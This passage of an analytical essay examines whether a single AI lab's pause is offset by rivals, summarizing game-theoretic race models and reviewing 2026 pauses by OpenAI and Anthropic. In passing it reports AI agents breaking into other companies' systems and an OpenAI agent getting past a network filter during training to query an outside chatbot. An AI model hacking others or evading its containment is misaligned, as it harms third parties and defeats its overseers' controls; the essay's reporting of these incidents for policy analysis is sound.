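1. The laboratory's own delay lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N, because it accounts for one Nth of the total.
2. The delay costs it r in discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N in worse odds of winning. Here κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, Π/(Π + NB).
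3. It accepts the delay if the fall in hazard is at least as large as these costs, which means that V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule delays all the laboratories together, so the hazard falls by the full V and no laboratory's odds of winning the race change. The delay is then worthwhile if V is at least r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent a month and π at one half. He fits κ at 0.075, so each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a given rival by about 8 per cent. A competing laboratory then accepts another month only if V is at least 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points.

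In this calibration, competing laboratories put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they put in 0.06 per cent, finish in 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk.

### Why rivals may slow down or speed up

When one shipowner gives more to a lighthouse, the others give less because the light is already brighter. In Gan's model, a fall in danger gives a laboratory no such reason to speed up. If one laboratory holds back and the danger falls, a rival is more likely to survive to enjoy its gains from speed, but it also has proportionately more to lose from the danger its own speed adds. These two effects cancel, so only the contest for the prize can change the rival's pace.

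His appendix works out the direction of that change. A month's head start raises a laboratory's chance of winning by κp(1 − p). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by what the laboratory already expects to have gives the proportional gain:

κ × Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

When a competitor holds back, p rises for each of the others, which affects this gain in two ways. As p moves towards one half, p(1 − p) grows, so an extra month wins more of the prize, which encourages rivals to speed up. But B + Πp also grows, so rivals have more to lose in a catastrophe. The same extra month is then worth less relative to what they could lose, which encourages them to slow down.

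The gain falls as p rises if Πp² is greater than B(1 − 2p). With equal laboratories, p is 1/N and the condition becomes Π/B > N(N − 2). Rivals slow down in response to a small step of restraint when this condition holds, and speed up when the prize is below the threshold. The table shows the threshold, and its last column converts it to a share of everything the industry stands to gain.

| Number of laboratories | Rivals slow down if the prize is more than | As a share of the industry's total stakes |
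|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 times B | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 times B | 2/3 |
| 5 | 15 times B | 3/4 |

With two laboratories, each has an even chance of winning, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum and any prize is enough to make the rival slow down. With more laboratories, each has a smaller chance, and one laboratory's restraint raises the others' chances of winning.

### One of three laboratories almost stops

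Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a prize of exactly three times B, so a little restraint by one laboratory has no effect on the others. But if one makes a large cut, reducing its research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three made the same cut, the risk would be 6 per cent.

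The two rivals slow down because each now has almost an even chance of the prize instead of one in three. By the formula above, a month's head start is then worth about 2.3 per cent of a rival's payoff instead of 2.5. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a laboratory that uses 35 per cent finishes after about 20 months instead of 18. This delay is small relative to the change in research because computing power keeps growing and research speed rises less than proportionally with the computing power used.

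We can use Gan's figures to calculate what the risk would be if the rivals had not reacted, which shows how much their response contributes. Gan does not report this result himself.

1. A 75 per cent risk means a survival chance of one in four, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). At equal speeds this is each laboratory's figure.
2. A laboratory that follows the common rule has a figure of about 0.060, which corresponds to a risk of 6 per cent.
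3. The average of 0.060, 1.386 and 1.386 is 0.944.
4. A cumulative hazard of 0.944 means a risk of about 61 per cent.

The first laboratory's restraint lowers the risk by 14 points, and the rivals' response lowers it by about four more. The crowding-out rate, measured in cumulative hazard, is roughly −0.2, meaning that the rivals slightly reinforce the restraint. The total reduction is still far smaller than under the common rule because two thirds of the hazard comes from laboratories that are still racing.

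Less drastic restraint also achieves only a fraction of what a rule would.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one laboratory is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The restrained laboratory also loses while others benefit. With these figures and B equal to 1, the payoff formula gives each laboratory about 0.48 when all three race. If one almost stops, its own payoff falls to about 0.38, since its chance of the prize drops to about 1 per cent, while each rival's payoff rises to about 1.0. Under the common rule all three get about 1.6. A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

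In Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the common pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its own research adds. Gan treats this result as a benchmark because real publication is delayed, covers only part of the research and also reaches foreign competitors.

### How much depends on the assumptions

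The inputs are assumptions about a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He assumes the 50 per cent research share and chooses κ so that competing laboratories will want that share.

This procedure cannot determine whether rivals speed up or slow down, because the research share determines only the product of κ and π, and the direction of the rivals' response depends only on the size of the prize. Gan gives no evidence for setting the prize at half of the industry's stakes, which is exactly the boundary between speeding up and slowing down when there are three laboratories.

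The formula does limit how strong the response can be. If one of three equal laboratories stops almost completely, a rival's gain from a month's head start rises by at most an eighth, when the prize is tiny, and falls by at most a quarter, when the prize is huge. It rises only if the prize is smaller than B. With a prize between B and three times B, rivals speed up after a small step of restraint but slow down after a near-complete halt. (These limits follow from the formula by arithmetic.)

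If the rivals went as fast as the model allows, they would put 95 per cent of their computing power into research and leave 5 per cent for safety. Gan puts the risk at about 81 per cent when all three laboratories do so. By the same arithmetic as before, the risk would be about 68 per cent if one laboratory almost stopped and the other two were at 95 per cent. The rivals would offset about 45 per cent of the restraint, and the risk would still be lower than at the start.

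Changing other inputs affects the level of risk more than the pattern of results. If a head start matters half as much, competing laboratories choose 8 per cent research and run a risk of 49 per cent. If it matters twice as much, they go to the 95 per cent limit. When Gan lowers the risk of an unrestrained race to 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. One laboratory's restraint would reduce it to about 18.5 per cent if rivals did not react, a little under a third of the reduction under the common rule.

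The calibration fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because no value of κ then makes competing laboratories choose 50 per cent research. The laboratories still race in these cases, but the model no longer reproduces the speed it was fitted to. Waiting also saves less in a race that short, because an extra month at each dangerous level of capability cancels more of the benefit of the extra safety research.

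The model assumes that each laboratory's computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the others do. In reality, a laboratory that held back might buy fewer chips, lose researchers and turn customers away, and its rivals could pick up all three. A similar effect matters a great deal for carbon emissions, because foreign buyers burn the coal that one country leaves unused. Laboratories in the model also choose a research share once and keep it, so no rival can watch what happens for six months and then change its share. Ignoring the movement of chips, researchers and customers to rivals probably makes the offset look too small, while fixing the research shares could bias it either way.

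### When only the leader creates the danger

Gan averages the hazards of all the laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead assume that the danger depends only on the more advanced of two firms, and let both firms change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, but only while the leading firm is above the threshold. The danger does not shrink as the leader moves further above it.

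In this model, safety depends on the firm that holds back least, just as the low island's protection depends on its lowest sea wall. A follower that slows down makes nobody safer while the leader keeps racing.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and two comparisons determine what the firms do.

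- If both firms advance at the safe speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, profits grow at α − β but the hazard is λ. Both are better off advancing at the safe speed if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).
- Suppose that the rival will race whatever happens. A leader at the threshold that keeps to the safe speed for one unit of time avoids a hazard of λ but gives up 1 − g units of capability, each worth α in profit growth. It therefore prefers to race if λ is less than (1 − g)α.

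With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is stable and the firms cannot sustain the safe speed. Above 1, racing by both firms is unstable because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races. Between the cutoffs, either racing or keeping to the safe speed is stable if each firm expects it of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a hazard equivalent to 0.9. A leader slightly ahead considers keeping to the safe speed while the follower races to catch up. If the follower would go on racing after drawing level, keeping to the safe speed gives the leader a discounted profit of 0.340 (taking its initial profit flow as 1), and racing at once gives 0.345. If the follower would instead join the leader at the safe speed, the same formulas give about 0.37 for keeping to it. The danger and costs are the same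 in both cases, which differ only in what the leader expects the follower to do.

The effect of a leader's restraint therefore changes over time if the follower keeps racing. Until the follower catches up, its progress does not add to the danger, and the crowding-out rate is 0. After that, the follower alone determines the danger, so further restraint by the former leader does not reduce it, and the rate is 1.

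Safe conduct is easier to sustain when safety advances faster, when the hazard is greater and when firms care more about the future. But if the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the firms can still end up in a race, each going fast because the other does, even when safety advances almost as fast as their top speed. If safety starts far behind, the leader does better to keep racing than to wait for it to catch up.

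These results assume that safety advances at a fixed speed that the firms cannot affect, but a real laboratory may do much of the safety research itself. They also assume that firms consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took wider losses into account.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm usually has more capable models internally than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, when the new model goes on sale. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

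If the hazard is below the first cutoff, the firms cannot keep to the safe speed with any lag. Above the second cutoff, they can do so however long the lag is, and between the two they can do so only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard, the longest lag the firms can tolerate is about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7, and at 0.5 they can tolerate none. These comparisons are calculated from the model's formula. Racing by both firms remains stable at every lag.

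The practical suggestion is to shorten the lag, for example by letting outside evaluators follow a firm's internal work and report on it. This would help rivals trust one another's restraint in the middle range, but it would not be enough where firms think the danger is small.

### How long a leader can halt and stay ahead

If a follower eventually draws level with a leader that has stopped, it matters how long this takes. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it copies what the leader has already found. Copying closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, and own research closes a fixed amount a. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

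ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and had been keeping pace with the leader. Each month it closes about 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap by copying and about 3.4 per cent of the original gap by its own research. When the leader halts, the follower at first closes a sixth of the original gap a month. After six months, 31 per cent of the gap is left and the follower is moving at less than half its initial speed, because it has less to copy. It catches up after 12 months, twice its original lag. The leader's halt therefore slows the follower even though the follower has not chosen to slow down. In the terms used for the lighthouse fund, this is a mild form of crowding in.

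The result depends on how much the follower copies, which nobody has measured directly. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guesses that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need roughly a year to catch up. The table gives catch-up times for followers six months behind. The later columns apply when both countries have agreed to pause and the follower secretly starts again during the pause. Catch-up times are shorter in these columns because the follower's computing power has kept growing.

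| Follower | Restarts at once | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of its progress comes from copying | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% comes from copying | 7.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| None comes from copying | 6.0 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No copying, and as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A leader that slows down instead of stopping stays ahead only if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In the calibration, keeping that pace takes about 0.86 per cent of the leader's computing power. If three laboratories used only the 0.06 per cent that would be best for them with no foreign competitor, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

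In this model, the leader can greatly reduce the risk by pausing alone while its lead lasts. If both countries race, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent, and if both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 per cent. The unilateral pause does almost as well because the follower is less advanced, and because the model assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first of them finishes. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how much this second assumption matters. A joint pause of 24 months leaves a risk of 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but 79 per cent if the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too.

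The effect of restraint also depends on its timing. A ceiling on the monthly risk that a country's laboratories may run slows them mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when their models are most dangerous. This lowers the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 per cent, but it lets the follower catch up at a high level of capability, and the global risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent. An early pause lowers the global risk because the follower is still far from the dangerous stage.

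If the follower copies the leader's findings at half the baseline rate, it takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. A leader that protected its findings could therefore pause for longer, although the model leaves out the downsides of protecting them.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who expect restraint to fail often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither race. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country gets there first and receives the larger payoff, and acceleration makes the result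 riskier. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both countries tend to accelerate, and neither can stop alone without losing out. If the perceived risks are larger, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe must be for a state to pause out of self-interest. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses takes every precaution but loses speed. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set to 1.

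The formulas give the smallest C at which a state would pause. The table lists these values for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the outcome. In the unequal case, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| State | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
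| Leader in an unequal pair | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Follower in an unequal pair | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Two equally matched states are in a prisoner's dilemma, or something close to it, if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If this ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses even without assurance that the other will. In the unequal pair, if the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though it expects the follower to race, and the follower does.

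The figure for a lone pause is so high because the pause reduces the risk so little. If two equally matched states both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the other wins about 82 per cent of the time and still takes the same risk, so the chance falls only to about 12 per cent. The thresholds are lower when states are less sure who will win or when the loser keeps more. Doubling the uncertainty, for instance, lowers the 8.9 threshold to about 2.2.

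An informal essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Suppose a win is worth W, a catastrophe is worth −D, and whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability q. If the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and not building is worth 0, so holding back is better if q is above W/(W + D). A state that considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as a win is good would hold back once q passed 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race does not affect this comparison.

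But if the other side is building, a state that stops gives up its chance to win without reducing the risk of catastrophe, because the other side runs that risk anyway. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The essay's case for a treaty therefore does not support a unilateral pause.

The disagreement with Abraham and colleagues is mostly about how governments rate the danger, since both sides accept that a state will race if it thinks the prize is worth more than the risk. The preprint also assumes, generously, that a paused state runs no risk and that one of the two states still wins safely in the end. If a moratorium only postponed the danger, it would be worth less and the thresholds would be higher.

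Roussel and colleagues cite three developments as evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously: a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but not that any government considers a catastrophe several times as bad as a win is good. Abraham and colleagues cite contrary evidence, such as the American government's AI plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership in AI.

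## AI developers' pauses in 2026 and how rivals responded

In Gan's model, the size of the prize, which nobody has measured, determines whether rivals speed up or slow down when one laboratory holds back. AI company leaders also disagree about how rivals would respond. In 2026 two of the leading American developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), each held back some of their work.

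### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's self-imposed safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Semafor reported that a new version had dropped the pledge for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. If it has such a lead, the policy still calls for delay, but only until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk or until it no longer has that lead.

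The policy therefore treats a pause as useful only until rivals catch up. The same pattern holds in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model when the follower keeps racing.

In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic argued that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims, and that the main result would be a change in who leads. The company preferred a pause in which well-funded laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped.

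Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Only the first reason concerns offset. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. Without an answer, we can't tell how much of his objection depends on rivals.

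In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for shared safety standards so that progress doesn't put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". That disadvantage would be a reason for common rules even if rivals didn't change their speed when a developer slowed down.

### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of everyone

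In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

The employees' position is consistent. In the lighthouse fund example, either owner can sensibly vote for a rule that makes both give $50 and still give only $33.3 until it passes, though that doesn't excuse giving nothing.

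In his November essay, Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, so he wants everybody to wait four to six times as long as his company does. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to investors and competition.

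Anthropic's wait applies to every model that "advances the frontier", while the wait in the proposed law would cover only much more capable ones. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents all the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Arguments that rivals would hold back too

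Amodei also makes a case for crowding in, which he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic adopts a careful practice, and other companies copy it because it helps them recruit. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and says those companies then become "much more interested" in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

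His evidence is his own recollection, and by practices he means safeguards and publications, not speed. He also admits that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

People who favour a lone pause argue that a company giving up billions of dollars would alarm governments in a way that essays do not. They cite the spring of 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. The head of Germany's federal information security office then called for a German AI safety institute. They also argue that rivals race partly because they expect to be overtaken, so a developer that pauses gives them less reason to race. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind,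 have both said, in effect, that they would stop if the others did.

Sceptics answer that a pause announced without evidence would confuse people more than alarm them. A company would have to show that its latest model is dangerous, that it can't fix the problem and that nobody else can either. It would also lose the revenue that pays for its safety research, and it could try such a pause only once.

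### A pause that gains time and loses influence

A third position is that a lone pause gains some time but loses some influence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from Amodei's essay, and a reader there set out the trade-off with rough numbers. If the probability that things go well is 80 per cent when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and 60 per cent when someone else does, stopping alone looks unwise.

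Suppose a short pause lowers Anthropic's chance of being first from one half to one third. If a good outcome is 20 percentage points more likely when Anthropic is first, the lost chance of being first lowers the probability of a good outcome by a sixth of 20 points, or about 3.3 points. The pause is worthwhile if the extra time, or the example it sets, raises that probability by more than 3.3 points regardless of who is first.

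Supporters of a pause mostly dispute the 20 points. If AI systems can do most of the work of making their successors safe, any leader that wants to keep control will have them do it. If making them safe is too hard for any company, it doesn't matter which one leads. Influence is valuable only when the difficulty is between these extremes, where a careful company would succeed and a careless one would fail.

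Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He thinks that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 6 to 12 percent of that time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI paused first. In July, a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models close to release.

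Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

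On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused much more of its work, and a few days later it cancelled the release of its next model. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

| Announced | Developer | Held back | Carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models near release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
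| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, with no end date | Work on less capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of other models, within the limits above |
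| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research and safety work |

These measures were small contributions compared with those in the theoretical models. In Gan's calculation, the restrained laboratory almost stops its capability research for the whole takeoff period. Anthropic released a new model the day after announcing its August measures, and OpenAI began releasing a new model 16 days after announcing its own measures.

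The size of the November delay is uncertain. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will recover part of the lost time. One LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic had finished training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule that out. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 people to follow, which it would have less reason to do if the pause were part of its normal schedule.

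### Why rivals' releases do not show a response

Competitors kept releasing models throughout these months. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to 9to5Mac. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a test version of V4 Flash on 21 August. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic's delay, counts four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November.

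The dates don't support the view that rivals offset the pauses by taking the opportunity to release models. Meta and xAI released their models before OpenAI announced its August pause, and Google released all four of its models before Anthropic announced its delay. Developers plan and train large models over months, so a model released three or five days after a rival's pause is the result of earlier decisions.

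The pauses were also too short to give rivals much to respond to. A competitor that heard on 18 August about a two-week pause had ten days before OpenAI restarted its largest run. To offset the pause, the competitor would have had to find spare chips and start an unplanned run, and the gap would have closed before that run finished.

Most of the pauses followed incidents, and rivals had incidents too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, disclosed between July and September. The incidents gave every developer a reason to slow down, whatever the others did, just as a storm gives both governments and private donors a reason to pay for a lighthouse.

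For the same reason, we can't assume that a rival's caution is imitation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Meta might have followed OpenAI, but it had disclosed in August that a Muse model had hacked another company, which was reason enough for a delay.

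Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in mid-August to a motor race under a caution flag, in which everyone slows down without a formal agreement. The following weeks do not support this comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models by the end of September.

Anthropic's November delay is the best case for a test, because it is longer and Amodei says that no incident prompted it. But it is too recent to provide one. A few hours later, OpenAI published its essay proposing limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability, but did not announce a matching delay. The essay was probably not a response to Anthropic, because OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed shared limits the week before. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the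 proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

To detect an offset, an observer would need to know what a rival had planned before the pause and see it bring forward a training run or give a larger share of its chips to research. Companies keep this information secret.

### The pledge that a rival matched

In one case a rival followed. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. In the lighthouse example, this is like one owner giving more and the other promising to raise his gift by the same amount.

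However, the pledge concerned oversight and did not limit the speed of development. Evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which it can do while speeding up development. Amodei put limits on speed in his second step, which requires coordination across the industry. OpenAI also had its own reasons to accept inspectors soon after its agents had attacked another company.

The companies have delivered less than they promised. thezvi writes that both let evaluators in, but neither gives them full employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. Still, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produced a useful estimate after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its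 models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI now helps with the work.

At that rate, a complete six-week halt would forgo about as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have the year before. By the same estimate, Anthropic had been accelerating while it was calling for a slower pace.

Evaluators could matter more for letting rivals see each other's conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain mutual restraint more easily when each learns quickly what the other is doing. OpenAI complains that it now makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to his staff in September about a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, though agreement with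 competitors looked difficult. Such an agreement would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

### Chips and cloud capacity

A laboratory that trains less needs fewer chips, and rivals could use the ones it gives up. Over several years the effect could be large, because a company that permanently slowed would order less from chipmakers and cloud providers, which have other customers waiting.

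In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have kept their chips. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of computing power can serve its own customers with any chips freed by a training pause. Anthropic continued smaller experiments and safety work during its delay. No source reports that either company gave up capacity that a competitor then took.

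### Staff

Researchers who want to work on the most powerful models might leave a company that pauses and take their knowledge with them. Anthropic's transfers are a test of this because they include people who led capabilities work.

The departures reported so far suggest that a company that slows down may keep employees who would otherwise resign because it was moving too fast. Siddiqui connects OpenAI's more cautious mood in September with employee resignations and warnings from former researchers. Amodei's account of why recruits choose Anthropic also fits this pattern. But the reports may be lopsided, because resignations over safety attract news coverage and quiet moves to faster competitors don't.

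### Customers

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledge such costs. They have an interest in saying so, since a costly pause looks more sincere and strengthens the case for binding everyone.

When a company holds back a finished model, customers are probably the first to respond, because they can switch in a day, whereas a delay in pretraining affects them only months later. Anthropic's decision to suspend general releases is therefore the part of its November announcement most likely to send business to rivals. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, a market where Anthropic competes. No published figures show that customers have switched.

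Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had earlier delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months before Claude reached the public, and took the early market. OpenAI would presumably have released ChatGPT anyway, so the episode is better evidence of what Anthropic lost by waiting than of how rivals respond to restraint.

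### Investment

Investors could move their money from a company that pauses to one that doesn't, which would let the rival buy more chips. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising about $81 billion, so its delay was the first that stock market investors could react to. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay.

That is the opposite of what the offset argument predicts, but it is one day's trading in a share that had been listed for less than two weeks and had fallen below its offer price the week before. Investors might have thought a six-week delay trivial, taken the warning about powerful AI as a sign that Anthropic's technology was valuable, or bought for unrelated reasons. They could have reacted very differently to a one-year pause.

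### Learning from the leader's models

Followers learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the leader stops, followers have less to copy, which tends to reduce how much they offset its pause, as in Gan's model of a leading country and a follower.

How much a pause sets back the leader depends on how far behind its rivals are. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's guess of four to eight months. Both estimates are judgements, and Amodei has a stake in the question because he also argues for stricter limits on chip exports to China.

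Test scores give the same order but don't convert neatly into a lead in months. In late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's general index with 58 points. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46, which would make it the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone may download). Its closest open-weight rivals on the index were also Chinese.

If Amodei's range is right, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China, but half the lead over an American competitor three months behind. A pause by one American company is therefore much more likely to hand the lead to a domestic rival than to a Chinese one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to set rules for one country's developers before any international agreement. Such rules in the United States would remove the offset among American companies, where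 the gaps are shortest.

A LessWrong commenter suspects that American companies have recently made distillation harder and that Chinese developers are falling behind as a result. If so, an American pause could last longer before anyone caught up, but it would also slow the followers less, because their progress would depend less on American models.

None of the pauses in 2026 tested whether a pause slows rivals by limiting what they can distil. Rivals can distil only from models they can use, and both companies kept their existing models available. A halt in training would affect rivals only when the expected next model failed to appear, and Anthropic's suspension of general releases is too recent to have had that effect.

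### Governments

The argument for reinforcement relies most on governments, which did act in these months. In August the White House drew up plans to vet frontier models before wide release. In September six technology companies signed its voluntary accord on superintelligence, which includes outside auditors, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

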